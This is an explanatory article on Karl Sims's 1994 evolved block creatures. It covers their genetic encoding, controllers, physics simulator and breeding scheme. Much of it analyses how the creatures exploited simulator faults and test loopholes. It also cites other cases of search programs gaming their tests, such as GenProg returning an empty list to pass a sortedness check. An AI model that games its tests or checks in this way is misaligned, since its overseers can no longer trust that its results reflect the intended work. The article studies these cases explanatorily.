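# Karl Sims's 1994 evolved block creatures and the exploits they found

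## How the 1994 system bred bodies and brains

Karl Sims's evolved virtual creatures are simulated animals made of jointed rectangular blocks. In 1994 he bred them for five tasks: swimming, walking, jumping, following a light, and competing with another creature for control of a cube. Sims wrote a simulated physical world, a code for describing creatures, and a scoring test for each task. Both the bodies and the controllers that moved them came from a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly copies its best-scoring candidates with random changes and tests the copies. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015) calls his creatures the first and most influential of their kind and says many of their behaviours have become benchmarks.

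Some of the creatures are also known for earning high scores in ways Sims had not intended. They exploited errors in the simulated physics or differences between what a test rewarded and what he wanted.

Sims studied life sciences at MIT, then took a master's degree at its Media Lab. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Karl Sims* (1998), he worked at Thinking Machines Corporation from 1984 to 1987 and again from 1990, as research scientist and artist-in-residence. The company built supercomputers from many processors working in parallel. According to the Computer History Museum, Danny Hillis co-founded it in 1982, and it declared bankruptcy in 1994, the year the creatures appeared. Sims told Bauman (2025), in *Karl Sims & Alexander Mordvintsev on Merging Technology and Biology*, that his job as artist-in-residence was to use simulations and graphics to show what the company's computer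 could do.

Sims used a Connection Machine CM-5 for the creatures. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and colleagues, 1992) describes a machine with between 32 and 16,384 processing nodes, each with a 32-megahertz processor, 32 megabytes of memory and a separate unit for fast arithmetic. According to the *Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing*'s entry *Connection Machine*, CM-5 systems took the top four places on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993. Sims reported his running times for 32 processors, the smallest size available. In the CM-1, the company's first model, all processors carried out the same instruction at the same moment, but the processors of a CM-5 could run different instructions. This suited the project because each creature's simulation was independent and some took longer than others, so each processor could work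 on one creature separately.

Two papers from July 1994 describe the system. Sims's *Evolving virtual creatures* appeared at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, and covers swimming, walking, jumping and following. His *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behaviour by Competition* appeared at Artificial Life IV, held at MIT on 6–8 July, and covers the contest for the cube. Both papers use the same genetic code and almost the same simulator. A creature's score depends only on its own performance in the SIGGRAPH paper, but also depends on an opponent in the Artificial Life paper. Sims also made a four-minute video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), with footage from both projects. The anthology *Seminal Graphics Papers: Pushing the Boundaries, Volume 2* later reprinted *Evolving virtual creatures*.

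### From a graph to a body

A genetic algorithm changes a description and tests the thing described. In terms borrowed from biology, the *genotype* is the coded description from which the program grows a creature's body and controller, and the *phenotype* is the grown creature, which the program tests in the simulated world. The test returns a single number, the creature's *fitness*. Selection in this system consists only of using that number to determine whether the creature survives and how many offspring it has.

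Other researchers had used automatic search to find controllers. In the cases Sims cited (by de Garis, by Ngo and Marks, and by van de Panne and Fiume), a person first designed the body, a two-dimensional stick figure, and the search found a way to move it. Sims encoded both the body and the controller in the genotype, so they could adapt to each other. For example, a flipper could lengthen in one generation and the circuit that drove it could change in the next.

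Genetic algorithms of the time typically stored a genotype as a string of binary digits or parameters. Sims used a directed graph, a set of nodes with one-way connections between them, because a graph can gain nodes and so has no fixed limit on its complexity. The program starts at the root node and builds a part, which is one rigid rectangular block. It then follows each connection from that node, builds the part that the next node describes, and continues until no connections remain.

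A node describes one part and the joint that ties the part to its parent. It holds:

- the dimensions of the block;
- the type of joint, one of seven (rigid, revolute, twist, universal, bend-twist, twist-bend and spherical), which settles the directions in which the part can turn;
- the limits of the joint, beyond which simulated springs push the part back;
- a recursive limit, which caps repetition;
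- a set of neurons;
- the connections to other nodes.

According to *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution* (2020), a connection specifies a new part's displacement, orientation, scale and reflection relative to its parent. Sims confined the point of attachment to the parent's surface and kept these values separate, so that a mutation could shift a limb along the body without also twisting it. Reflection turns a whole branch into its mirror image.

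Body parts repeat when a connection forms a loop by leading back to its own node or to one the program has already used. A node's recursive limit sets how many parts it may produce within a loop, which stops the body from growing forever. A connection can also carry a terminal-only flag, which makes the program follow it only after the loop has reached its limit. This allows a chain of segments to end in a hand or tail without having one on every segment.

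The following creature is an illustration and not one of Sims's. Take three nodes: a trunk, a limb and a tail. The names are only for the reader, since the genetic code has no categories such as leg or head. The trunk is the root. It is a block 4 units long, 2 wide and 1 high, with a recursive limit of 2, and four connections leave it. One leads back to the trunk itself, at the rear face, with a scale of one half. Two lead to the limb, one at the left side and one at the right side with reflection. The last leads to the tail, also at the rear face, with the terminal-only flag. The limb is a block of 3 × 1 × ½ on a revolute joint, which is a hinge. The tail is a block of 2 × 1 × 1. Suppose that a change of scale carries over to everything that grows beyond it. The program then builds these parts:

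| Part | Node | Grows from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trunk | nothing (root) | 4 × 2 × 1 |
| 2 | limb | part 1, left | 3 × 1 × ½ |
| 3 | limb, mirrored | part 1, right | 3 × 1 × ½ |
| 4 | trunk | part 1, rear | 2 × 1 × ½ |
| 5 | limb | part 4, left | 1½ × ½ × ¼ |
| 6 | limb, mirrored | part 4, right | 1½ × ½ × ¼ |
| 7 | tail | part 4, rear | 1 × ½ × ½ |

Part 1 gets no tail because the loop has not yet reached its limit. The loop reaches its limit at part 4, so the program ignores the connection back to the trunk and follows the one to the tail. In total, three nodes and four connections produce seven parts.

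If a mutation raises the trunk's recursive limit from 2 to 3, the offspring has ten parts: three trunk parts of shrinking size, six limbs and still one tail. A mutation that lengthened the limb node would lengthen all six limbs together. Symmetrical and segmented bodies therefore have short descriptions, and a random change has a fair chance of producing another coherent body. If the six limbs were coded separately, separate changes to them would mostly produce lopsided bodies.

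### The controller

The controller, which Sims called a brain, passes sensor values through a network of neurons and sends the results to effectors, which are outputs that each apply a force or torque at a joint. Every signal is a single number that can be positive or negative, so one effector can both push and pull, where an animal would need a pair of muscles.

Sims used three kinds of sensor. A joint-angle sensor gives the current angle of a joint, with one value for each direction in which the joint can move. A contact sensor sits on a face of a part and reads 1 when something touches that face and −1 otherwise. The reading is the same whether the face touches the ground or another part of the creature's body. A photosensor gives the direction of the light relative to the part that carries it, as three numbers. Sims switched sensors on or off to suit the task, using contact sensors for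 land and photosensors for following the light.

Each neuron applies one of 23 functions, which the genotype specifies, whereas each unit in an ordinary neural network adds up its inputs and applies one fixed function to the sum. Some of the 23 do arithmetic, such as sum, product, divide, minimum, absolute value and cosine. Others compare or choose, such as greater-than, if and sum-threshold. The rest depend on time. An integrating neuron accumulates its input, a memory neuron keeps a value, and two kinds of oscillator produce a wave or a sawtooth even when their inputs never change. A neuron has at most three inputs, each from another neuron, a sensor or a constant, and the program multiplies each input by a weight before use. Sims compared the result to a dataflow program. He conceded that it was probably less true to biology than a network of simple summing units, but hoped that it made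 interesting behaviour more likely to evolve.

The oscillators make rhythmic movement easy to evolve, since one oscillator connected to one effector is enough to move a limb back and forth. Feedback is just as simple, because an effector can take its value directly from a sensor. If a hinge's angle sensor is connected to the hinge's own effector with a negative weight, the joint behaves like a spring, and the effector drives it back harder the further it bends from its zero position.

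Most neurons live inside a node of the body graph, so the full genotype is a graph whose nodes contain smaller graphs. When the program grows a part, it also grows that part's neurons. In the seven-part creature above, an oscillator placed in the limb node would appear four times, once in each limb, and each copy would run independently. To allow coordination, a neuron or effector can also receive signals from the parent part and from child parts. Sims also allowed a central group of neurons that belongs to no part and that the program copies only once. A single oscillator in that group could drive all four limbs in time, while the local neurons adjusted each stroke to the angle of its own joint. Every part except the root carries the effectors for the joint that attaches it to its parent. The root has no parent and therefore no joint to drive, as *Creature Evolver*, a later programmer's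 account of his own version of the system, also points out.

One of the creatures that Sims printed in full is a swimmer with four similar flippers. Its genotype contains the flipper's circuit once, but the grown controller contains four copies, each with sensors and effectors for its flipper, connected to a few central neurons that include a wave and a sawtooth oscillator. Sims remarked that it can be hard to work out exactly how such a controller functions, and that some of its components may do nothing. He considered it an advantage that the method can succeed without anyone understanding the circuit. Anyone who wants to know why a creature scored well has to watch it move, since reading its genotype seldom reveals the reason. Decades later, Sims told Bauman that he had used genetic algorithms to create neural nets, rather than using neural nets to create things.

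Effectors need a ceiling, or a creature could win by sheer force. Sims gave each one a maximum strength proportional to the maximum cross-sectional area of the two parts that it joins:

$$F_{\max} = k \, A_{\max}$$

A creature's mass grows with its volume, but the strength of its effectors grows only with area. Doubling every length makes each effector 4 times as strong and the body 8 times as heavy, which halves the force available per unit of mass. In general, enlarging a creature by a factor $s$ multiplies its force per unit of mass by $s^2/s^3 = 1/s$, so a successful design does not keep its performance when a mutation merely enlarges it. Sims chose this rule because real muscles and bodies follow it.

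If the rule uses the area of the larger of the two parts, a thin flipper on a thick trunk gets a motor sized for the trunk. Small parts gain even more at a hinge, where the effector applies a torque. A block's resistance to turning grows with the fifth power of its length, so if the torque limit grows only with the square, halving all the lengths makes the possible angular acceleration eight times as large.

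### The simulated world and the test

The simulator is built from standard components. Featherstone's articulated-body method computes the acceleration of every part from the current velocities and the forces on the creature, in time proportional to the number of parts. Numerical integration turns those accelerations into new velocities and positions, one short interval at a time. Collision detection finds parts that overlap with each other or the ground, collision response computes the forces that push them apart, and friction resists sliding where surfaces touch. To simulate water, the program turns gravity off and adds a viscous force against every exposed moving surface. The controller updates twice per physics step, so signals take less simulated time to cross several neurons.

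The program grows a creature and checks that its body is usable. It then tests the creature by placing it in the world, running the physics and the controller together for a fixed period, perhaps ten simulated seconds, and computing the fitness from the motion.

To test how well a creature follows a light, the program runs several trials with the light in a different place each time and averages the speeds at which the creature approaches it. A creature that just swims straight ahead scores well only when the light is in front of it, so the average favours creatures that steer. Some of the creatures Sims evolved this way followed the light wherever it was, and others followed it from most directions but failed to turn at certain angles. Some swimmers had fins that turned them in response to the photosensors, and others changed the angle of their paddles as they beat. Sims could also make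 a follower flee the light by reversing the sign of its photosensor signals.

Testing the creatures took by far the most computing time, so Sims cut weak trials short. At intervals during a trial, the program estimated the creature's fitness so far and stopped the trial if the creature was not moving at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation. In principle, this could eliminate a creature that started badly but would have finished well.

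### One generation

The algorithm started from random graphs. Sims could have seeded a population with a creature he designed himself, but he didn't for the creatures in the SIGGRAPH paper. A typical population had 300 members. After the tests, the best-scoring fifth (60 creatures) survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places.

The 60 survivors did not contribute equally. Each had offspring in proportion to its fitness, so a survivor with fitness $f_i$ could expect

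$$240 \times \frac{f_i}{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{60}}$$

of them. An average survivor got four and one with twice the average fitness got eight. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* describes this as fitness-proportionate selection with elitism, where elitism means that the best individuals pass unaltered into the next generation. Sims's scheme was harsher than the label suggests, because four fifths of the population had no offspring at all.

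For each new creature the program picked one of three methods at random:

- Asexual copying, with a probability of 40%, takes one parent's graph and mutates it.
- Crossover, at 30%, lines up the nodes of two parents in the order in which the computer stores them. It copies nodes from the first parent up to a random point and then switches to the second, possibly more than once. Connections keep pointing to the same positions in the row, and the program reassigns at random any that now point past its end.
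- Grafting, also at 30%, copies the first parent, takes one of its connections at random and points it at a random node of the second parent. That node comes across with everything that hangs from it, and any nodes of the first parent that have lost their connection drop out.

On average, 96 of the 240 offspring came from a single parent and 144 from two. Grafting can change anatomy more drastically than the other kind of mating because it can attach one creature's whole limb, including its circuit, to another creature's body. Offspring of two parents sometimes mutated too, but at a reduced rate.

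Mutation followed a set order. The program first altered the values inside the nodes, flipping yes-or-no settings and adding random amounts to numbers. These amounts were mostly small and were scaled to the number's current size, so large values could change a lot and small ones could be finely adjusted. The program then added one random node to the graph. Next it altered the values in the connections, sometimes pointing one at a different node, and then added some connections and removed others. Last, it deleted every node that no connection led to. The new node survived only if a connection happened to be made to it, so it was usually deleted too. The program mutated the body graph before the neural graphs inside it, because the inputs available to a neuron depend on which parts are neighbours.

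Sims made each element's chance of mutation inversely proportional to the size of the graph. With a fixed chance, a small graph would often have gone unchanged, and a large one would have changed in so many places that the offspring hardly resembled its parent. In a graph of $n$ elements, each had a $c/n$ chance of mutating, so the expected number of mutations was $c$ whatever the graph's size, and Sims set $c$ to at least one. This scaling meant that large, complicated creatures could keep improving by small steps.

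A run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 creatures. The first generation supplied 300, and each of the other 99 added 240 newcomers:

$$300 + 99 \times 240 = 24{,}060$$

The number of distinct designs must have been somewhat lower, because an average of one mutation per copy leaves some copies with none. Sims wrote that such a run took about three hours on 32 processors. One processor held the population, did the breeding, and sent genotypes to the other 31, which grew and tested the creatures and returned the fitness values. At ten seconds each, 24,060 tests amount to about 67 hours of simulated time, while 31 processors working for three hours supply 93 hours of computing. The simulation therefore ran a little slower than real time, which is consistent with Sims's statement that most tests ran in nearly real time.

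To keep every processor busy, the program started breeding the next generation before the slowest tests had finished. It left the creatures still being tested out of that round or, in the version for the contest, gave them a fitness of zero. Creatures whose motion took a lot of computation were therefore at a disadvantage, however well they swam or walked.

A single run tends to end with a population of closely related creatures, but separate runs can produce quite different solutions to the same task. Sims therefore made many runs of 50 to 100 generations each and looked at the most successful creatures from every run. He chose the creatures shown in the papers and the video from among these. He didn't report the number of runs, so readers can't tell from the published work how often a run produced a good swimmer, a poor one or an exploit.

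### Simulator faults and test loopholes

This cycle does not check how a creature earned its score. High-scoring creatures have offspring, and whatever produced their scores gets refined over later generations. An exploit is a way of scoring well that the experimenter did not intend. It can come from either a *simulator fault*, which is an error in the computed physics that lets a creature gain energy or momentum from nothing, or a *test loophole*, where the physics is computed correctly but the test rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted.

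*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes to which Sims contributed, makes a similar distinction between "unintended debugging" and "misspecified fitness functions". Two of its cases from outside Sims's work show the difference. In 1997 Robert Feldt used a genetic algorithm to design the braking of aircraft as they land on a carrier, and it almost immediately produced near-perfect solutions. They used forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the program got the physics wrong and scored the landing as perfectly gentle. In the other case, researchers set the program GenProg to repair a faulty sorting routine and scored each candidate by whether its output was in order. GenProg arrived at a version that always returned an empty list. The computer scored it correctly, but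 the researchers had chosen the wrong measure, because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

One can tell a simulator fault from a loophole in the test by imagining the same creature in a flawless simulator. If its score collapses, the creature relied on a fault, and the repair is better numerical methods. If the score stands, the test has a loophole, which requires a different measurement or different starting conditions because better physics won't close it.

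An error in the simulated physics can also be an error in the fitness test. Lehman and colleagues also report a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, which ended with all the atoms at a single point. They classify this as a misspecified fitness function, although the error was in a physical model that allowed an impossible arrangement. In that project, the energy model was itself the fitness function. In Sims's system, the physics and the test are separate. The simulator computes how a creature moves, and the test takes a speed, a height or a distance from the result.

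## Swimming and the errors of numerical integration

A swimmer in Sims's world floats without gravity, and a viscous force resists each of its exposed surfaces as it moves. This force is proportional to the area of the surface and to its normal velocity, the part of its velocity at right angles to the surface. For a face of area $A$ and normal velocity $v_n$, the force is

$$F = -c\,A\,v_n$$

where $c$ sets how thick the water is. A face that slides along its own plane has a normal velocity of zero and meets no resistance. Take a flipper of 2 × 1 × 1/10. Moving broadside, it pushes against the water with a face of area 2. Moving edge first, it presents an area of only 0.2 and meets a tenth of the drag. The water itself never moves, so a stroke leaves no wake or eddies behind it. Sims called this a simple approximation, though good enough for realistic-looking swimming and paddling.

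The force is proportional to speed, so a plate that travels a distance $d$ face-on through the water receives the same total push (force multiplied by time), $cAd$, however fast it moves. A fast stroke one way and a slow return along the same path therefore cancel out. A flipper has to return at a different angle or by a different route to give the creature a net push.

The program measured fitness as swimming speed, based on the movement of the creature's centre of mass. Sims used the greatest distance the centre of mass reached from its starting point, to reward straight swimming over circling. For example, a creature that swims at 1 unit per second for ten seconds around a circle with a circumference of 5 units covers 10 units, as much as one that swims straight ahead at the same speed. But it never gets more than 1.6 units from where it began.

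Sims also gave extra weight to velocities in the final phase of the test. Otherwise a creature could have scored well with one hard stroke at the start. For example, a creature that reached 5 units per second with its first stroke and then drifted, with drag reducing its speed exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second, would travel 9.9 units in ten seconds. That is about as far as a steady swimmer would go at 1 unit per second. But in the last two seconds, the drifter would move only 0.12 units, while the steady swimmer would move 2. Sims didn't publish the weights.

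Both rules closed loopholes in the test but did not address errors in the simulated physics. A creature that travelled straight and kept going would pass even if its speed came from such an error.

### Twitching for free energy

According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest rule for turning accelerations into motion. The method worked well for typical movement, but errors could accumulate when body parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts quickly, and the errors gave them "free energy" that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The account dates from 24 years after Sims's work and doesn't give the twitching frequencies, the sizes of the parts or the length of the simulator's time steps.

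Sims published no analysis of this fault, so the calculations below are reconstructions. They apply textbook results about the Euler method to a simulated world like his, with round numbers for illustration, to show how twitching could have raised a creature's fitness score.

The Euler method advances the simulation in integration steps of length $h$. At the start of each step, the program calculates every velocity and acceleration, then treats them as constant until the next step. Witkin and Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, illustrate the resulting error with a point that should move in a circle forever. Each step moves the point along a tangent to the circle, so it lands on a slightly larger circle and gradually spirals outward. Shorter steps slow this drift but never eliminate it.

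A part that swings back and forth on a spring follows such a circle if one plots its position against its velocity, suitably scaled. Let $x$ be its displacement from rest, $v$ its velocity, and $\omega$ its angular frequency, which is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. The spring gives it an acceleration of $-\omega^2 x$. One Euler step produces

$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

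The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and in the real world it would stay constant. When one puts the new position and velocity into this formula, the two terms that contain the product $xv$ have opposite signs and cancel, but the squared terms remain. Rosen, in *Part 1*, a chapter of course notes on numerical methods, carries out the algebra and arrives at

$$E' = E\left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right)$$

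The factor is larger than 1 for any step length, so the part gains energy at every step, and the gains compound. With $h = 1/150$ second, a part that swings once per second multiplies its energy by about 1.3 in one second. A part that swings five times per second multiplies it by about 630, which makes its movements 25 times as fast. The growth rate depends on the square of the frequency, so five times the frequency makes the exponent roughly 25 times as large. This fits the report that typical motion looked fine and fast motion went wrong.

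The step of 1/150 second is the shortest in the range Sims gave for his published simulator. Nobody has reported the step used in the earlier version. With a step of 1/30 second, the longest in the published range, the energy of even the slow part would grow by a factor of 3.6 every second.

The formula applies only to forces that depend on position. In Sims's creatures, these came from the simulated springs at the limits of every joint and from effectors that took their signal from the angle sensor of their own joint. An effector driven only by an oscillator neuron, whose signal depends on time, doesn't produce runaway growth, because an error in the part's position doesn't affect the next push. But if such an effector pushes a part against its joint limit, the spring there adds a force that does depend on position.

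The growth also had a limit, because each effector had a maximum strength. A spring made from an effector stops pulling harder once it reaches that maximum. A figure such as 630 describes how fast the error builds while the movement is still small, but is little help in predicting the final speed.

### Why small parts suited the exploit

The reports mention small parts in particular. Sims's rule for effector strength helps to explain this, since halving all lengths makes a part's possible angular acceleration eight times as large. A joint that acts as a spring then has eight times the $\omega^2$, and the growth rate of its energy is also about eight times as high. In the example above, halving the lengths raises the frequency from 1 to 2.8 swings per second, and the energy grows about eightfold in a second instead of by 30%.

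Drag works against this. Water slows a moving part at a rate $k$, the fraction of its speed that it would lose per second if the drag stayed constant. The drag force on a part grows with its area and its mass with its volume, so $k$ is inversely proportional to size: a part of half the size loses speed twice as readily. With drag included, each Euler step multiplies the energy of the swinging part, averaged over a swing, by

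$$1 + (\omega h)^2 - hk$$

The part gains energy only if $h\omega^2$ is greater than $k$. Halving all lengths multiplies $h\omega^2$ by eight and $k$ by two, so shrinking increases the error more than the drag. The table shows this for a part that swings once per second at full size and has a drag rate of 1 per second, with $h = 1/150$ second.

| Length of the part | Swings per second | Drag rate $k$ (per second) | Energy left after 1 second, true physics | Energy left after 1 second, Euler |
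|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| ½ | 2.8 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| ¼ | 8 | 4 | 0.02 | about 225,000 |

At full size, the error makes the swing die away more slowly, which an observer would hardly notice. At half size, the drag and the error nearly balance. At a quarter of the size, the simulated part's motion would grow rapidly until its effector reached the limit. Evolution could get from the first row to the last by small mutations of the part's dimensions. The first small reductions would slightly lower the energy left in the swing. Once the part had lost a little over a tenth of its length, every further reduction would leave more energy.

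The centre of mass of a creature in water moves only if the water pushes on it. A creature that gained energy from integration errors by twitching a limb therefore still had to turn that energy into thrust, for instance by beating a flipper at changing angles, much harder than its effector alone could have driven it.

Drag itself offers another route, because the Euler method gets it wrong too. Consider a part with no spring at all that coasts through the water at velocity $v$. Real drag slows it smoothly towards zero. The Euler method computes the drag at the start of the step and applies it for the whole step, which gives

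$$v' = (1 - hk)\,v$$

If $hk$ is small, this is nearly right. If $hk$ exceeds 1, the drag reverses the part's direction. If $hk$ exceeds 2, the part's speed also grows with every step. Witkin and Baraff derive the same two thresholds for any quantity that should decay steadily to zero.

For a plate moving face-on, thickness is the dimension that matters, because it determines the plate's mass per unit of area. Suppose a plate has a drag rate of 100 per second. After a step of 1/150 second, the Euler method leaves it with a third of its speed, when it should have about half. At half the thickness, the plate ends the step moving backwards at a third of its original speed. At a quarter of the thickness, each step reverses the plate's motion and multiplies its speed by 1.67, so after ten steps (a fifteenth of a second) it is moving 165 times as fast as it was at the start.

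A creature could exploit the error even between the two thresholds, where the plate still loses energy. Real drag can at most bring the plate to rest, so the impulse from the water can't exceed the plate's momentum. With $hk = 1.8$, the Euler method applies 1.8 times that momentum in a single step. Later steps would cancel the excess if the creature left the plate alone, but if it turned the plate before then, it could keep some of the excess as thrust.

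The overshoot requires heavy drag, however. For $hk$ to exceed 1 with a step of 1/150 second, real water would have to remove more than 63% of the part's speed within that one step. With a step of 1/30 second, $k$ needs to be only a fifth as large. Without the value of $c$ or the length of the early step, we can't tell whether Sims's twitching creatures met this condition. The spring error is the more likely explanation because it needs less extreme conditions and fits the word "twitching" better.

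That judgement depends on which Euler method Sims used, which neither he nor Lehman and colleagues have specified. Programmers use the name loosely for at least two rules. The one above, forward Euler, moves the part with its old velocity. A near-identical rule called Euler-Cromer updates the velocity first and then moves the part with the new one:

$$v' = v - h\omega^2 x, \qquad x' = x + hv'$$

Durham University's *Harmonic motion*, a lecture on simulating a pendulum, compares forward Euler with Euler-Cromer. Forward Euler adds energy at every step, but the errors of Euler-Cromer cancel over a full swing. If Sims's first simulator used Euler-Cromer, a simple spring would have gained no energy until $\omega h$ exceeded 2, which means about 48 swings per second at a step of 1/150 second. The drag error would remain, because both methods compute drag from the velocity at the start of the step.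 Joint-limit springs could also have been stiff enough to cross the threshold, particularly when they acted on very light parts. Either method therefore leaves errors that creatures could exploit with small, fast parts, though the errors differ.

### The Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method

The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which addresses two weaknesses of the Euler method, its fixed step length and its assumption that rates of change stay constant during a step.

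A Runge-Kutta method computes the rates of change at several points within a step and takes their weighted average. The classic fourth-order version first computes the rates at the start of the step. It uses them to estimate the state halfway through and computes the rates there, then repeats the halfway estimate with the improved rates, and finally computes the rates at the end. The two halfway samples get twice the weight of the other two. For a part on a spring, the later samples include the change in the spring's pull during the step, while Euler's method uses only the pull at the start.

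Witkin and Baraff explain that the error of one Euler step is proportional to $h^2$, and that of a fourth-order step to $h^5$. Halving the step size $h$ therefore cuts the error per step to a quarter with Euler's method and to 1/32 with a fourth-order method.

Erwin Fehlberg, at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, developed a way to estimate the error of each step with little extra computation. His *Low-Order Classical Runge-Kutta Formulas with Stepsize Control* (Fehlberg, 1969) presents pairs of formulas that share their samples. In the pair relevant here, five samples give a fourth-order result, and a sixth allows a fifth-order result. The difference between the two results approximates the error of the fourth-order one. If the difference is too large, the program shortens the step, and if it is very small, the program can lengthen it. Fehlberg intended the formulas for heat-flow problems,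 where the same kind of decay that appears in water drag limits the step. The better of his two sets of coefficients also reduced the largest error terms to 2/13 of those in the classic fourth-order formula.

One can repeat the earlier calculation with these coefficients. For a part on a spring, without drag, the fourth-order formula multiplies the energy at each step by approximately

$$1 + \frac{5}{936}(\omega h)^6$$

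This is slightly more than 1, so the method still adds some energy. But $\omega h$ is well below 1 for most movements, so its sixth power is tiny. The part that swings five times per second, whose energy grew 630-fold under forward Euler, gains about 0.007% in a second at the same step length. The quarter-size part in the table would gain about 0.1% per second, while drag removes 98% of its energy.

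Each step of the new method takes six samples, while an Euler step takes one. With the same amount of computing, forward Euler could therefore take six times as many steps, each 1/900 second long. The energy of the part that oscillates five times per second would still triple every second.

The automatic step length covers the cases where the formula alone would fail. At one step per 1/30 second, the same part would gain about 16% per second even with Fehlberg's formula. With $hk = 2.67$, the fourth-order formula throws a very thin plate backwards at nearly half its speed, much as the Euler method did, but less violently. In both cases the fourth-order and fifth-order results disagree, and a program with a sensible tolerance would shorten the step. Sims reported that his simulator typically took between 1 and 5 steps for each frame of 1/30 second. Slow creatures could thus be simulated with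 long steps, while fast movement took more computing time. Twitching harder no longer made a creature's physics less accurate, at least as long as the error estimate caught the errors.

Because this rule uses an estimate of the error itself, a creature can't get longer steps merely by having a small body. That was possible in a later project on soft robots by Cheney and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues also describe. There, the program chose the step length from the number of cells in a robot's body, on the assumption that bodies with more cells were less stable. Robots evolved to have only a few cells and so got long, coarse steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed the cells out again made the robots vibrate and carried them along. The researchers had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and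 change the rule for the step length.

The claim that Sims adopted the Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method to stop the twitching is an inference. Lehman and colleagues mention that the first simulator used the Euler method and that someone patched the exploits, but they don't name the replacement. Sims names it in his 1994 papers without mentioning the Euler method or the twitchers, although he warns that creatures will find and use any leak of energy, down to round-off errors. The two accounts fit together well, and the change of method would have removed nearly all of the gain from twitching. Sims may also have had other reasons for the change, since a better method allows longer steps and therefore faster tests.

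### The swimmers that evolved

With the faults patched, most of the successful swimmers were simple, and Sims reported many that paddled or wagged a tail. Other runs produced more complex creatures. A few pulled themselves along with specialised sculling appendages, which work like an oar swept from side to side. Some used a pair of symmetrical flippers, and others had many similar flippers.

Several runs ended with water snakes, chains of many segments that wound through the water in waves. The drag rule is enough to explain how they moved. A segment that lies at an angle to the direction of travel and swings sideways meets resistance at right angles to its long face, and part of that force points along the direction of travel. If the segment's face makes an angle $\theta$ with that direction and it swings sideways at speed $u$, the part of the force along the path is

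$$c\,A\,u\,\sin\theta\,\cos\theta$$

The forward or backward push from a swinging segment is greatest when the segment slants at 45 degrees. Its direction depends on which way the segment slants as it swings. When a wave runs down the body from head to tail, each segment reverses its slant at the same moment as its swing, so the push is forwards throughout. The snake meets little drag because it slides lengthwise through the water and only its ends face the direction of travel.

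Sims later placed one of these snakes on land and evolved it further, and its descendants crawled.

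## Jumping and the fault in self-collision

Sims scored jumpers by the height of their lowest part above the ground, using either the maximum or the average of that height over the trial. A creature gains nothing from being tall or raising an arm, because all its parts have to be off the ground at once. Peter Krčah, who later built his own version of the system, instead tracked the block that was lowest at the start. Lehman and colleagues report that this created a loophole.

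The two versions reward different movements. A creature that leaves the ground at speed $v$ rises by $v^2/2g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands after a time $2v/g$. Its average height during the flight is two thirds of the peak. For a single leap in a trial of length $T$, the average over the whole trial is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{v^2}{2g}\cdot\frac{2v}{gT} = \frac{2v^3}{3g^2T}$$

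Scoring creatures by average height rather than maximum height favours continual hopping over one high leap. A creature that takes off once at 3 metres per second rises 46 cm, but its height averages only 1.9 cm over ten seconds. A creature that hopped without pause to a height of 3 cm would average 2 cm and score higher.

Jumping produced fewer distinct strategies than swimming or walking. Sims reported a number of simple jumpers but described none of them in detail, though he included jumping in his 1994 video. He didn't explain the lack of variety, but a plausible reason is that a jumper only has to push down hard against the ground. Once it is in the air, it can tuck its parts up, but it can't change the path of its centre of mass.

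The rule for effector strength also narrows the choice, because it gives small creatures an advantage in jumping. A hinged leg does work equal to its torque multiplied by the angle it turns through. Under this rule, a creature half as long can do a quarter of the work but has only an eighth of the weight to lift, so its push can raise its centre of mass twice as high.

### Corners, paddles and clacking parts

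Some creatures got off the ground through *self-collision*, which is contact between two parts of the same creature, rather than a proper jump. According to Lehman and colleagues, they brought corners of two parts together in a certain way, triggering an error in the collision detection and response code that threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers". The account doesn't give the heights they reached, describe their bodies or specify the angle at which the corners had to meet.

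In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes creatures that developed paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulated physics defined conservation of momentum. In the earliest of the three accounts, a 1997 mailing-list post titled *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, Witham wrote that a bug in the physics let creatures gain momentum by "clacking two parts together", and that Sims found the bug because the creatures evolved to exploit it.

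These accounts could all describe one fault. In each, two parts of a creature knock together and the whole body gains motion it shouldn't have. The direction of that motion would depend on how the parts met, so the same error could have lifted a jumper and pushed another creature along the ground. But Lehman and colleagues mention corners and the jumping test, while Hayles mentions paddles and locomotion without specifying land or water. Witham names neither the body parts nor the task. The sources don't establish whether Sims's simulation had two separate bugs or people retold one bug in different ways.

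### Why a creature can't lift itself by hitting itself

When one part of a body pushes another, the second pushes back on the first with an equal force in the opposite direction. If one adds up the forces on all the parts, these internal pairs cancel and only the forces from outside remain:

$$M\,a_{\text{cm}} = F_{\text{gravity}} + F_{\text{ground}} + F_{\text{water}}$$

Here $M$ is the mass of the whole creature and $a_{\text{cm}}$ is the acceleration of its centre of mass. A real jumper rises because its legs push down on the ground and the ground pushes back up. In mid-air, gravity is the only external force, so collisions between the creature's parts cannot slow its fall.

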